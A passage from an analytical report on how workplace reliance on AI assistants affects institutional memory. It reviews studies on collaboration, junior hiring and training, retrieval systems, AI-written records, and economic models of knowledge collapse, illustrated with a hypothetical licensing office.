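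Some of this decline may be harmless or even welcome. MIT Sloan explains that Copilot helped people write more accurate code, so there was less to review and fix together, and the people who ran large projects were less likely to burn out. But developers with a question or a problem also turned to Copilot instead of their peers, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Beyond productivity*. Two of the five authors worked for Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, which sell Copilot. The figure may also not apply to offices. Many GitHub contributors have never met and have little reason to be in touch once they no longer need help. People who share an office also talk in person, such as over lunch, and a website doesn't record those conversations.

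*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment. In it, 248 knowledge workers read descriptions of work tasks, some done with AI and some without, and said how they would then feel about asking a colleague for help. They were less inclined to ask after working with AI, especially when the task was brainstorming. The effect was weaker among managers and when colleagues could see how the workers were using AI. Because the researchers controlled the descriptions, the difference can be attributed to AI, but people do not always act as they say they would in an imagined situation. The paper also cites a survey of service employees in China by Yu and colleagues, in which those who worked more with AI asked for help less, apparently because they felt they already had what they needed.

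*When AI Joins the Team!* (Annunziata, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 152 software professionals who all used AI tools. In work that depended on specialist knowledge, those who used AI more also consulted colleagues more, and those who consulted colleagues more reported fewer signs of fragmented knowledge. The paper concludes that AI complements these conversations when people use it with discernment. However, the survey cannot show whether using AI led people to consult colleagues more. Careful workers may both use AI thoughtfully and talk to their colleagues, and teams that communicate well may find it easier to adopt AI.

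These results are compatible if AI replaces some kinds of questions and leads people to ask others. A developer who no longer needs help with an error message may have more time to discuss the design. None of the studies followed the same office teams long enough to show whether such conversations make up for the ones that stopped.

### How a team loses track of who knows what

Annunziata and colleagues stress that, in the theory of transactive memory, repeated contact between people keeps a group's knowledge of who knows what up to date. By this account, asking a colleague a question helps maintain that knowledge as well as getting an answer.

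Suppose that Tom, a new officer in the licensing office, has to decide whether a café may have live music in its courtyard. Amina handled a similar case last year. Tom asks a model, which finds the policy and gives him a sound answer. Several other things then fail to happen:

1. Tom doesn't find out that Amina knows about courtyards.
2. Amina doesn't find out that Tom now deals with live music. When the police tell her about a better way to measure noise, she does not think to pass it on to him.
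3. She hears nothing about the new café, so what she knows about courtyards stops at last year's case.
4. The officers at the next desks, who would have overheard the conversation, don't learn about either colleague.
5. A year later, residents threaten to sue over the courtyard in Amina's case. The model can't explain why the office allowed music there, because the reason never reached the file. Tom needs Amina, but he asks three other people first.

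Tom's answers were good, so the office had no reason to notice a problem before the fifth step. Meanwhile, people leave or move to other subjects, so what officers know about each other goes out of date. If a fifth of what was still correct became wrong each year and nobody updated it, about half would be correct after three years.

*Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing knowledge through AI, notes that written lists of experts, an obvious substitute, go out of date and that people quietly stop using them. A list also omits expertise that nobody thought to record, such as what Amina learned from a month of arguments with the harbour authority.

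No one knows how many questions teammates can stop asking each other before they lose track of who knows what. Questions like "Which form do I need?" reveal little about colleagues' expertise, so if the model took over only those, the rest might be enough to keep the team's awareness current. The Anthropic employee who depended on the team 80% less called the remaining 20% "crucial" and still went to talk to them. Newcomers have a harder time because they don't yet know which questions are worth taking to a person, or to whom. They often find out by asking something trivial and getting a longer answer than they expected.

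### Law, consulting, finance and government

Heavy use of AI agents has spread beyond programming, at least inside AI companies. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many output tokens (the pieces of text that models produce) in June 2026 as in November 2025. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that Codex, the company's agent, now produces more than 85% of the tokens that the average lawyer or recruiter there generates. An agent can use many tokens on intermediate steps, so the lawyers were probably not doing 13 times as much legal work. The figures also don't show whether the lawyers still know their contracts as well as they did before. Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work for OpenAI, say that its use of AI is not typical of other organizations, since its staff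 know the models well and can use them without limit.

AI may have changed work less in ordinary offices. Johnston and colleagues describe a 2025 field experiment by Dillon and colleagues, who gave workers an AI tool for email, meetings and writing. The workers saved time, but the amount and mix of their tasks showed little sign of change. If they were still doing the same analysis as before, they probably lost little practice in it. But the tool was an assistant built into office software, and agents that take on whole tasks may have a different effect.

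Bienefeld and colleagues studied intensive-care teams that could consult an AI system for diagnosis. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) reports that these teams came up with more new hypotheses and spoke up more often when they treated the AI as a source of knowledge, but only if they were already performing well. This suggests that AI can stimulate discussion in a good team. But members of an intensive-care team work side by side on the same patient, so they can all hear what the AI suggests and argue about it, while an analyst working alone with a chatbot has no colleagues there to do so.

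There is a theory about how relying on AI affects managers, but so far little evidence. Dirk Lindebaum and colleagues warn of "epistemic deskilling", a gradual loss of judgement that sets in when managers under time pressure ask a chatbot for a solution instead of talking to the people involved. Lindebaum told Dunham (2026), in an interview for *AI can solve the problem. But what happens to the manager?*, that this stops managers "from engaging with the real world". The theory also predicts that managers who know they will have to answer for a decision will think the problem through, and may even improve.

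No published study appears to have measured whether teams in law firms, consultancies, banks or government departments lose knowledge when they delegate analysis and drafting to language models. The Finnish accounting firm is still the closest case, though it used a much older kind of software. The results from software teams may not apply well to these organizations. A civil service that moves its staff every two years already expects them to take over files they did not write. It may therefore have less to lose from delegation, or it may depend even more on the few people who stay. Law firms and consultancies could be more exposed, because they train junior staff on the tasks that models do well, such as summarizing documents and writing first drafts.

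### When juniors' tasks go to a model

Professional training has long relied on work that helps both the senior and the junior. A law partner gives a junior lawyer a contract to draft because it saves the partner time, and the junior learns from drafting it and from the partner's corrections, without a separate training budget. If a model can produce the draft in two minutes, giving it to the junior takes the partner longer. Training then becomes a separate expense that somebody has to approve.

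*Shadow Learning* (2019), by the organizational researcher Matthew Beane, documented a similar change in operating theatres. Beane spent two years observing robotic and traditional surgery at five sites and interviewed people at 13 leading American teaching hospitals. In traditional open surgery, the surgeon needs another pair of hands, so trainees take part from the start and do more as they improve. With a surgical robot, one surgeon controls the instruments from a console and needs far less help. Trainees in robotic surgery spent much of their time watching, and the approved way of learning stopped working for most of them.

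A minority became competent anyway, through what Beane calls shadow learning. They specialized in robotic surgery early, at the expense of their general training. They rehearsed away from the operating table, for example with simulators and videos, and they operated near the limit of their ability with little supervision. Hospitals tolerated this, although it went against their norms and policies. One result, according to Beane, was that some new surgeons were overly specialized and there were too few experts to meet demand.

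An expert still operated the robots in that study, but the effect on trainees when the expert stops needing their help carries over to AI. In an office, the effect could be worse because the expert may stop practising as well. However, juniors in offices have a way to practise that Beane's trainees lacked, if their employers allow them the time. A junior lawyer can draft a contract herself, compare it with the model's version and ask the model about the differences, with no risk to the client, whereas a trainee surgeon can't repeat an operation on the same patient.

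A model may also give better answers than a busy colleague, as the senior engineer at Anthropic acknowledged. But one participant in van Heesch and colleagues' discussion thought the link through which colleagues passed on experience had been lost. Both may be right, since a model can answer a junior's question well, but a senior colleague might also tell her something she did not know to ask about, such as why the team gave up on the same idea two years ago.

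### Are organizations hiring fewer juniors?

Organizations can pass knowledge on only to the juniors they hire, however well they train them. Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether AI is reducing junior hiring.

In a paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) did not find a general loss of jobs in the United States, but they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Canada's national statistics agency found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Hiring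 of young people there had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026).

The Canadian result is a reason not to attribute every decline in junior hiring to AI. Interest rates rose sharply in many countries at about the time ChatGPT appeared, and employers who expect a slowdown often stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone. Comparing jobs that are more and less exposed to AI addresses part of this problem, but it can still mislead if the more exposed jobs, many of them in technology, had also grown fastest during the pandemic.

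The French pattern, in which headcount holds steady while fewer young people join, would be the hardest threat to institutional memory to notice, because the organization keeps its experienced staff and looks healthy until they retire. An office that hires no juniors for five years will have nobody with less than five years of experience, and five years later it will have nobody with between five and ten, even if it starts hiring juniors again. It can recruit experienced people from elsewhere, but they won't know its history, and this won't work if every office in the field has also stopped hiring juniors.

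### Layoffs, turnover and remote work

Many of the companies that adopted AI fastest were also cutting staff. 404 Media's *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains* quotes anonymous developers who feel they are losing their skills. It also lists recent job cuts that companies had linked to AI, including about 8,000 at Meta, a tenth of its workforce, and about 1,000 at Snapchat. When a tenth of the staff leave, they take knowledge with them, and those who remain have less time to explain things to each other. A developer on such a team might well blame AI for a system no one understands, even if the person who understood it had been laid off.

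Ordinary turnover and remote work have similar effects. Annunziata and colleagues note that departures disrupt a software team's knowledge of who knows what, and that distributed work reduces the informal conversations through which people build and update that knowledge. The studies differ in how well they can rule out turnover and remote work as causes.

| Finding | Basis | Could layoffs, turnover or remote work explain it? |
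|---|---|---|
| Less collaboration after getting Copilot | Recorded activity | Probably not much of it, if the natural experiment is sound |
| Less inclination to ask colleagues after using AI | Answers about imagined situations | No, because the researchers varied the use of AI |
| Fewer questions from juniors at Anthropic | Interviews | Possibly in part, for instance if teams changed as the company grew |
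| Developers unable to explain their own team's code | Blogs and group discussions | Yes, especially where the people who wrote it have left |
| Less hiring of young people in exposed jobs | Employment data | Yes, as part of a wider slowdown in hiring |

The evidence that AI itself is responsible is therefore strongest for changes in whom people ask, and much weaker for the loss of knowledge that is supposed to follow. Layoffs can also be a result of AI use rather than a separate cause of that loss. If a company dismissed people because a model could do their work, delegating to AI indirectly caused the loss of what they knew. AI played no part in the loss if the company would have dismissed them anyway and only gave AI as the reason. Outsiders can rarely tell which happened, and managers may not be sure themselves.

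## Whether the AI system can hold the memory instead

An AI system may hold the knowledge that staff no longer gain from their work, so the organization does not necessarily lose it. People forget old cases, change jobs and retire. An assistant with access to an office's files, messages and past decisions does not forget or leave, and it can answer at any hour. If its answers are good enough, the office loses little by relying on it instead of on staff memory.

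Candelon, a private equity partner and former consultant, makes this case with Vayssières and two other co-authors in a 2025 Fortune commentary, *Why GenAI could be the ‘corporate archaeologist’ that every company needs*. They point out that older knowledge management systems required somebody to decide in advance what to keep and under which heading. A language model can sort records when a question comes up, so an email that nobody thought to file may turn out to be useful ten years later.

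Candelon and colleagues' main example is a project in which models analysed more than 200 years of Harvard University's records, some of them handwritten. In 1752 the university's president earned nearly twice as much as the steward, who managed the residences. By 1779, during war and high inflation, the steward's salary had more than tripled and the president's had fallen. Few companies would pay a historian to look for such patterns in their old ledgers. Candelon and colleagues attribute the shift to a change of priorities in a crisis, but this is their own interpretation, because Harvard's ledgers contain only the salaries. One of them led the project, and some companies in the article are past or present clients of their employers.

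The argument that an AI system can hold the memory is stronger than the examples given for it. A file on a disk has a retention rate close to 1 in the retention formula. When offices with good archives have forgotten things, it has mostly been because nobody could find the records, as with Pilkington's boxes, and language models are good at finding things.

### From stored records to an answer

Suppose Amina has left the licensing office, and a new officer wants to know what happened the last time somebody applied to run a bar on a boat. A typical system would handle the question in four steps:

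1. Storing: the system copies the office's files, emails and meeting transcripts and cuts them into short passages.
2. Indexing: a program converts each passage into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, so passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. It can also attach a date and an author.
3. Retrieval: the program converts the question in the same way and picks out the passages with the closest numbers. It can therefore find Amina's email to the harbour authority even if she wrote "barge".
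4. Answering: the model receives the question together with these passages and writes a reply, ideally saying which passage supports which statement.

Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The model does not change, so if someone deletes Amina's emails, the next answer will lack whatever was in them. Newer systems can search several times and open whole files, but they still have to select what to include, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once and tends to perform worse as irrelevant material builds up. The other approach changes the model by training it further on the office's records.

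Agents that carry out tasks also need to know how the organization does things, and staff can write instructions for them. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes 87 sets of instructions, called skills, at Yahoo, where Bakal works. Each skill covers a task's purpose, the steps, the tools, the limits and what to do next, and may include an automatic check of the result. In a survey, 67 engineers estimated that the skills saved them an average of 2.6 hours a week.

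Bakal cites studies with conflicting results on simpler instruction files for coding agents. In one, the files cut agents' running time by 28%. In another, agents completed fewer tasks with the files, and costs rose by more than 20%. Writing good instructions evidently takes skill, and the writer has to know the work well.

### Passing on the habits of skilled workers

The best evidence that AI can spread know-how comes from customer support, where staff turnover is 60% a year by industry estimates. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions for a large American software company in online chats averaging about 40 minutes. In late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave many of them an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model.

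The assistant's developer had trained it on past chats, labelled with results such as whether the worker had solved the problem and how long it took. The training gave more weight to chats by top performers, so the assistant could pick up habits that those workers might never have listed, such as when to ask another question before offering a solution. It suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents. Workers could ignore its suggestions, and on average they used 38% of them.

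Workers with the assistant solved 15% more problems an hour. The least skilled fifth solved 36% more, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change in speed and a slight drop in quality. New workers with the assistant did as well after two months as those without it did after more than six. Less skilled workers also showed signs of writing more like skilled ones.

The assistant sometimes broke down for a few minutes to a few hours, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could see how people worked without it. During these outages, workers still finished chats 15% to 25% faster than before they had the assistant. The gain was close to zero if the outage came after one month of use, but clear after three. Workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the start gained most, while those who had mostly ignored them gained nothing.

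By contrast, staff at the Finnish accounting firm could not do the work once the software was gone. The support workers still ran each conversation themselves and saw at once how the customer reacted to a suggested reply, while the accountants sent off finished reports and heard nothing back.

The outage result is less certain than the study's other results. Large outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy. Chats were 10% to 15% shorter when the assistant was working and even shorter during outages, which makes little sense if the assistant helped at all. The chats during outages may have been easier. The researchers could also measure only how long these chats lasted, not whether the worker solved the problem.

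The paper covers one tool in one company with a fairly stable product, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) notes in a summary. When the assistant had too little training data on a subject, it suggested nothing. The best workers came to follow its suggestions as readily as everyone else did, although the quality of their work slipped, and the developer kept training the assistant on their chats. The assistant showed no decline during the study, but it could have less to learn from later if the best workers mostly repeat its suggestions.

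*Generative AI at Work* measured mostly speed. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a newer randomized experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, likewise found that customer-service workers responded faster with AI, but an objective measure of service quality did not improve. The paper leaves open whether workers learn or lose skills in the long run.

### Guidance that experts did not write themselves

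The support assistant absorbed skilled workers' habits without putting them into words. In a newer experiment, a model wrote down such habits. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) used short online conversations in which primary-school pupils made mistakes in mathematics. Each conversation came with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. Other researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and condensed their answers into a three-step framework.

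Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o read 320 of these conversations and extract how the experts thought. In the first study, GPT-4o wrote replies to new mistakes, and these scored higher when it used the guidance from the conversations than when it used the experts' own framework. In the second study, 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics wrote replies, most of them after reading some form of guidance. The table shows how far their replies fell short of an expert's reply to the same pupil, on a scale from 0 to 10.

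| Guidance the novices received | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Three steps based on interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Written by the model without seeing any conversations | 0.48 |
| Drawn from conversations, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| Drawn from conversations, in any format | −0.09 |

Novices given the guidance in the last row scored about as well as experts. But most of that guidance's advantage over the experts' framework was in how caring the replies sounded, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. The guidance told tutors to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, whereas the experts' framework listed encouragement among about ten possible strategies, where a novice could easily overlook it.

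The format clearly mattered too, because when the model had to fit what it found into three steps, its guidance was no better than the experts'. Some of the experts' difficulty may therefore have come from the format the interviewers used to record their knowledge. An expert could also easily have said "Start by praising the attempt", so it is knowledge that people leave unstated rather than knowledge they cannot state. Even so, an office would gain a lot if a model could find such habits in its records, because the people who have them often don't think to mention them.

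GPT-4o also did the main scoring. Experienced tutors broadly agreed with its rankings, though less on usefulness than on caring. Nobody measured whether the pupils learned more. Guidance from an older, weaker model didn't help, but many offices now have stronger models than any in the study, so the need for a stronger model may not be much of an obstacle.

Where there are no recordings, a model could interview the staff. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that questions employees about an undocumented data table, follows their suggestions about whom to ask next and keeps improving its description. In 820 of 864 simulations (94.9%), the final description covered every column of the table. The agent often achieved this without reaching the one employee who knew everything.

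The employees, however, were simulated by language models, each given a written summary of what its employee knew. Real employees may be busy, misremember, or suspect that they are training their replacement. A column counted as "covered" if the description merely mentioned it. The agent also recovered scattered explicit knowledge, not the tacit knowledge in the paper's title. Zuin and colleagues describe early results with real staff at their own company as encouraging, but give no figures.

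### Reasons and failures that never reached the files

An AI system can retrieve only what somebody recorded. If Amina settled the boat case in a telephone call with the harbour master, the file may contain just the decision and two standard conditions. The new officer will get an accurate summary of the file and may mistake it for the full story of the case. A colleague who had been there could suggest asking the harbour master, or at least say that there was more to the case. The assistant can at most report that the file contains no reason for the decision, and only if it has been instructed to check.

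Recording every meeting would narrow this gap, and AI makes that cheap. But people speak differently when they know there will be a transcript, and they may share some of their frankest reasons only in unrecorded conversations. A transcript also can't include what nobody knows, such as the role of the impurity in Fogbank.

Failures are even less likely to be in the files. Suppose officers have talked a dozen owners out of applying for rooftop bars because the first two caused repeated problems. The office has no applications from those owners, and so no refusals. A model that searches the files for rooftop bars will find a few successful ones, and its answer may imply that they rarely cause problems. Managers also have their own reasons to keep a failed project out of the record.

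The customer-support developer had a large advantage here because its data included unsuccessful chats and each chat was labelled with how it ended. Most offices don't label their decisions by outcome. A licence file seldom records whether the neighbours could sleep afterwards, so a model can learn from it what the office usually decided but not which decisions were good.

### Old rules that look current

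An archive keeps outdated rules along with current ones. Suppose the city changed its noise limit last year. The office may have one memo on the new limit and three hundred reports that apply the old one, all of which closely match a question about noise. Unless the system takes account of dates and has a record of which document replaced which, it may answer with the old limit and cite several genuine sources for it.

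Deleting the old reports would be a mistake, since the office needs them if somebody challenges a decision from that time. *Towards Reversible Forgetting* (Yash, Roy and Bhattacharjee, 2026) proposes that systems sort their records into three groups. Active records are available for everyday questions. Dormant records stay out of ordinary searches but can return if they become relevant again, as when a financial crisis resembles an earlier one. Retired records return only if a person allows it.

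In this design, a program scores each record on how relevant, useful and reliable it is, and subtracts points for age and potential harm. A record becomes dormant after several low scores in a row. To become active again, it must score well repeatedly and improve answers in a trial run that affects no real decisions. The system logs each of these changes so staff can later find out why it stopped using a record.

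Yash and colleagues present this as an untested design. It would help with rules that have an obvious successor, but less with practices that lapsed without an announcement, such as a condition that officers stopped imposing because the courts kept striking it out. Someone who handles these cases would know that the practice had lapsed, and would have to tell the system.

### Plausible reasons in records written by AI

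Suppose the head of the office refuses a late licence mainly because a police sergeant phoned her about the owner's previous bar. She asks a model to write up the decision. The model has the application and the policy but no record of the call, so it writes that the premises are close to homes and that late opening would risk disturbance. The note is accurate and reads well, so she signs it. Two years later another officer asks why the office refused, and the assistant retrieves the note, which omits the main reason. The office may then refuse a licence to the next owner on that street, citing a decision that was mainly about the first owner's previous bar.

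Long before AI, officials wrote reasons for their decisions that were neater than the real ones. But an official who does this knows the real reason, and colleagues can ask about it later. If the head only skimmed an AI-drafted note before signing it, she may come to remember the decision the way the note describes it.

Models can also change the reasons they are given. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports three studies, one of which compared edits of the same text by people and by models. It concludes that models significantly alter the meaning of what people write. An officer who asks a model only to make her note clearer may therefore get back a note with a slightly different meaning.

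The problem could grow when a model retrieves text that a model wrote. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, had models answer questions from web pages, turned the answers into new articles, added them to the sources and repeated the process. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. A single article of its own could be enough to start this, because the model cited its own writing more often than other sources of similar quality.

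Druck and Smith work for a marketing company, and they chose questions with many reasonable answers, such as who the best video-game streamers are. An office usually wants the same answer to the same question each time. Repeating the first answer would be a problem if it was wrong or hid a disagreement among officers that was worth knowing about.

Training on such records carries a similar risk. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) reports on models repeatedly retrained on clinical text that earlier versions had written. By the third round, discharge instructions for intensive-care patients contained more stock phrases than useful clinical content, while the models' confidence in their own text rose. The models were small, and an organization could avoid the worst of this by keeping its original records and marking which records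 AI wrote.

### "Workslop" and "knowledge decay"

According to several reports in 2026, poor AI-written text was already damaging companies' records. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* (2026) describes a June article by two management professors, Matthias Holweg and Thomas Davenport, who call the problem "knowledge decay". By this account, colleagues waste time checking and redoing polished but faulty work, errors build up across departments, and staff stop trusting internal documents. OODA Loop's *Your AI strategy may be training employees to stop thinking* quotes their warning that business processes "start to deteriorate".

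The figures in this coverage come from *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025), an earlier article in the same magazine. It drew on a survey of 1,150 full-time US workers by BetterUp Labs and a Stanford laboratory. According to The Next Web, 41% said they had received workslop in the past month, and each case took them almost two hours on average to sort out.

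People in the survey answered questions about their colleagues' work and their own time. The survey did not examine any company's records, and The Next Web acknowledges that nobody has tested the idea of knowledge decay in a controlled study. There is still a plausible mechanism. Fahn and Li, economists writing for the University of Hong Kong, observe that length and polish were a rough sign of effort before AI but no longer are. A retrieval system makes this worse, because a memo about noise with little substance may match a question about noise as well as a careful one does. Colleagues who remember that a report was rushed can discount it, but the index rarely includes that knowledge.

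### When the vendor, the model or the contract changes

An experienced colleague may resign, but an AI system can become unavailable to the entire office at once. In September 2020, an engineer working for the developer of the customer-support assistant crashed the assistant during a test, and for a time almost no chats received suggestions. The contract also limited how many people could use the assistant, so when the company reached that number, it added no more workers to it until somebody left.

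If an office permanently loses its AI vendor, how much knowledge it loses depends on where that knowledge is stored. Files, transcripts and written instructions in ordinary formats will work with another company's model, although someone has to rebuild the index and check the answers. If the vendor trained the office's knowledge into its own model, the office usually can't take that model with it. A new vendor would have to repeat the training from the original records, which is possible only if the office kept them and still has the right to use them.

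An office can protect itself from some of this by downloading a model and running it on its own computers, but it then has to maintain the model. It would still have to replace the model eventually, and a new one may interpret the same instructions differently. To notice the change, the office needs people who know what the old answers were like and which were right.

### When staff cannot tell that an answer is wrong

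The people who depend most on the stored memory are the least able to correct it. If the assistant gives the noise limit as 50 decibels, an experienced officer may remember that the limit has changed. A new officer has only the assistant's answer and its sources, which may be genuine but out of date.

The background review in *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI materials for a university course, suggests that AI helped weaker performers most when it supplied expertise they lacked, as in customer support, or worked on tasks it did reliably well. Results were worse, or more unequal, when users had to judge the advice themselves. Management consultants who used AI on a task beyond its ability were less likely to get the right answer than those who worked without it. Entrepreneurs in Kenya had to decide which parts of the AI's open-ended advice to follow.

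More recent models would get many of those tasks right. An office's own past is a harder case, because a better model can't work out from general knowledge why a particular licence was refused. It may be better at detecting contradictions between files, and it could send staff a question about them, which helps as long as someone still knows the answer.

### What can be stored and what needs practice

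The evidence supports different conclusions for different kinds of knowledge.

| Knowledge | Can an AI system keep it? | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, rules and past decisions | Yes, often better than people do | Someone marks what has changed |
| Habits visible in many recorded examples | Often, at least in customer support and tutoring | Examples of skilled work, with their results |
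| Reasons for decisions | Only if someone stated the real ones | A record made at the time by a person who knew them |
| Who knows what | Partly, from the names on documents | Staff who are still there and still deal with the subject |
| Judgement about new cases and what people will tolerate | Past examples, but not how standards are changing | People who still decide cases and see what follows |

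The first two rows cover much of what a newcomer needs, and an office with high turnover might retain more knowledge with such a system than it ever has. An assistant could even help staff learn who knows what. For example, it could answer the question about the boat and add that Amina handled the last case and now works at the harbour authority.

For the last row, a model may well recommend sensible decisions, since it can learn from thousands of old ones. But residents keep revising how much noise they will accept on their street. Old files show what they accepted in the past, so somebody has to keep finding out what they accept now, by talking to them and by sometimes making a decision that turns out badly.

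The customer-support assistant and the tutoring guidance also came from records of people doing the work themselves. If the licensing office stops deciding late-night applications without a model in 2027, its records of people doing that work will also end that year.

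## When the loss of knowledge feeds on itself

The retention formula predicts that know-how levels off when an office delegates most of a task, because staff still practise the rest. But they may practise less as their knowledge declines, as in the feedback loop at the Finnish accounting firm. In 2026 economists and management scholars published several mathematical models of such feedback, which help explain when the loss levels off and when it keeps growing.

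### How shared knowledge could vanish

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describe a whole society in which people need two kinds of knowledge to make good decisions. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to everybody and goes out of date as the world changes. Context-specific knowledge concerns a single case, such as one patient's symptoms. The argument has four steps:

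1. The same effort produces both kinds. A programmer who tracks down a fault repairs her own system and also learns something that would help other programmers.
2. She makes the effort for the sake of her own system. Her contribution to general knowledge is too small to benefit her noticeably, so she ignores it.
3. An AI assistant starts giving accurate advice on individual cases. People make less effort, and so add less to general knowledge.
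4. With less general knowledge, knowing the details of a case is worth less, so the next generation makes even less effort.

In simplified notation, three equations describe this:

Y = p + b·e + A

e = [v·b·G(X)·g(Y)]^ε

X(next) = 1 / (d + 1/(X + c·N·e))

The first gives a person's knowledge of her own case, Y, as the sum of what she already knew (p), what she learns through effort (b per unit of effort e) and the accuracy of the AI's advice (A).

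The second gives her effort. G(X) is the probability that general knowledge, X, is good enough for the decision, and v is the value of getting both parts right. g(Y) is how much a little more knowledge of the case would improve her chances. It falls as the advice gets better, so her effort falls too. The exponent ε (epsilon) is the elasticity of effort, roughly the percentage by which effort drops when the reward for it drops by 1%.

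The third equation gives the next generation's general knowledge. N people share what they learn, each adding c per unit of effort, and d is how fast the world changes. Suppose general knowledge, X, is 4 and d is 0.05. If nobody contributes, X falls to 3.33 in one period. Keeping it at 4 takes total contributions of 1 every period. If contributions halve and stay there, X levels off at about 2.9.

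The loss can feed on itself only if people contribute less as X falls, and ε determines whether their effort drops below what is needed to keep X steady. When X is already small, cutting it to a quarter halves the reward for effort and cuts the contribution needed to a sixteenth. If ε is 4, effort also falls to a sixteenth, which is just enough, but if ε is 5, effort falls to a thirty-second and X keeps shrinking. Knowledge collapse, the stable state in which people have stopped producing shared knowledge, is therefore a trap only when ε is above 4. That threshold comes from the model's particular formulas, and different assumptions about how effort adds to general knowledge would change it.

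When ε is above 4 and the advice is not too accurate, general knowledge has a tipping point. A society that starts above it settles at a high level of general knowledge, while one that starts below it ends up with none. More accurate advice raises the tipping point and lowers the high level until the two meet. Beyond that accuracy, general knowledge vanishes no matter how much the society started with. When ε is below 4, a society does not get stuck with no general knowledge, but better advice still leaves people with less of it.

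### Why better advice can leave people worse off

In this model, people who take good advice and save themselves the effort are making no mistake. They are better off, but others lose what they would have learned from that effort. As advice becomes more accurate, further improvements help less, while general knowledge becomes scarcer and losing more of it does more harm. At some level of accuracy, the harm from further improvement begins to exceed the benefit.

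The model therefore has a best level of accuracy, which may be close to the level at which collapse becomes certain. When ε is above 4 and very many people share their knowledge, the best level is more than 80% of that threshold. By contrast, better sharing of what people have learned always makes them better off in the model.

The bleakest result depends on the strong assumption that advice about a case is worthless without general knowledge. That assumption is hard to reconcile with an assistant that can explain both the disease and the patient's symptoms. Acemoglu and colleagues also assume at first that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, then relax this in two ways. If AI helps people pool what they know, the main result still holds as long as that help doesn't improve too quickly. If AI makes discoveries of its own, general knowledge never falls to zero, although more accurate advice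 still reduces it. AI can already make discoveries in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but no computer can check how much noise the residents of a street will put up with.

The model is purely theoretical. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel (2026) compares it with the partial evidence available, including a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The decline fits the third step of the argument, but it does not show that programmers know less, since many may be getting the same answers from an assistant. Kallel concludes that catastrophe is not guaranteed and that the remedy is to pool validated human knowledge better.

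### The missing grandmothers

Everyone in a generation is alike in this model, and each generation chooses its effort once and is then replaced by the next. The humanities scholar Hollis Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real generations overlap. In every population that anthropologists have studied, roughly a third of adult women are past childbearing age and still productive, and they devote much of their effort to the young. Experienced professionals can play a similar role. They care about what their apprentices learn and about their own reputations, so good AI advice on individual cases doesn't remove their reason to teach.

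In the equations, such people add a fixed amount to general knowledge each period, so it can't fall to zero. Robbins points out that Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar had already shown this for discoveries made by AI. Even a small group would make a large difference. In the example above, a contribution of 1 kept X at 4. If experienced people supplied only a tenth of that and everyone else stopped contributing, X would level off at about 1.4, about a third of its former level.

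The objection rules out a fall to zero, but knowledge could still settle far below where it began. It also assumes a supply of experienced people. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that today's experts get so much out of AI because they built their judgement before it existed, and that the conditions that produced them are eroding. If no junior officer decides late-night applications now, the licensing office will have no one with long experience of deciding them in twenty years. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar do not appear to have published a formal reply.

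### One assistant for everyone or several

Shared knowledge can also deteriorate while people keep contributing to it, if an AI system learns from beliefs it has helped to form. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a standard model of how opinions spread. Each person starts with one piece of first-hand information and then repeatedly averages her view with those of the people she listens to. An AI system also averages everybody's views, and people give its answer some weight.

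People listen mostly to their own group, so the views of the larger group count for too much even without AI. An AI system that retrains quickly on current views picks up this distortion and feeds it back. Past a certain retraining speed, almost no way of weighting the training data reliably improves on having no AI, where "reliably" means that the improvement holds for every degree of reliance on AI and over a range of social divisions. With slower retraining, some weightings do reliably improve on having no AI.

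The alternative is a separate system for each subject, trained on the people with first-hand knowledge of it. In the model, these local systems improve learning on every subject. Replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one subject, because the global system has to use the same weights for all of them. If a city's assistant gives extra weight to licensing officers, it will do well on noise and badly on building heights, where the planners know more.

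A real assistant doesn't have to work like this, since a retrieval system can draw on the licensing files for one question and the planning files for the next. The local systems also have a built-in advantage because each one learns from the right people. A city that wanted to copy them would first have to know who those people are, and staff lose track of that when they stop asking each other questions.

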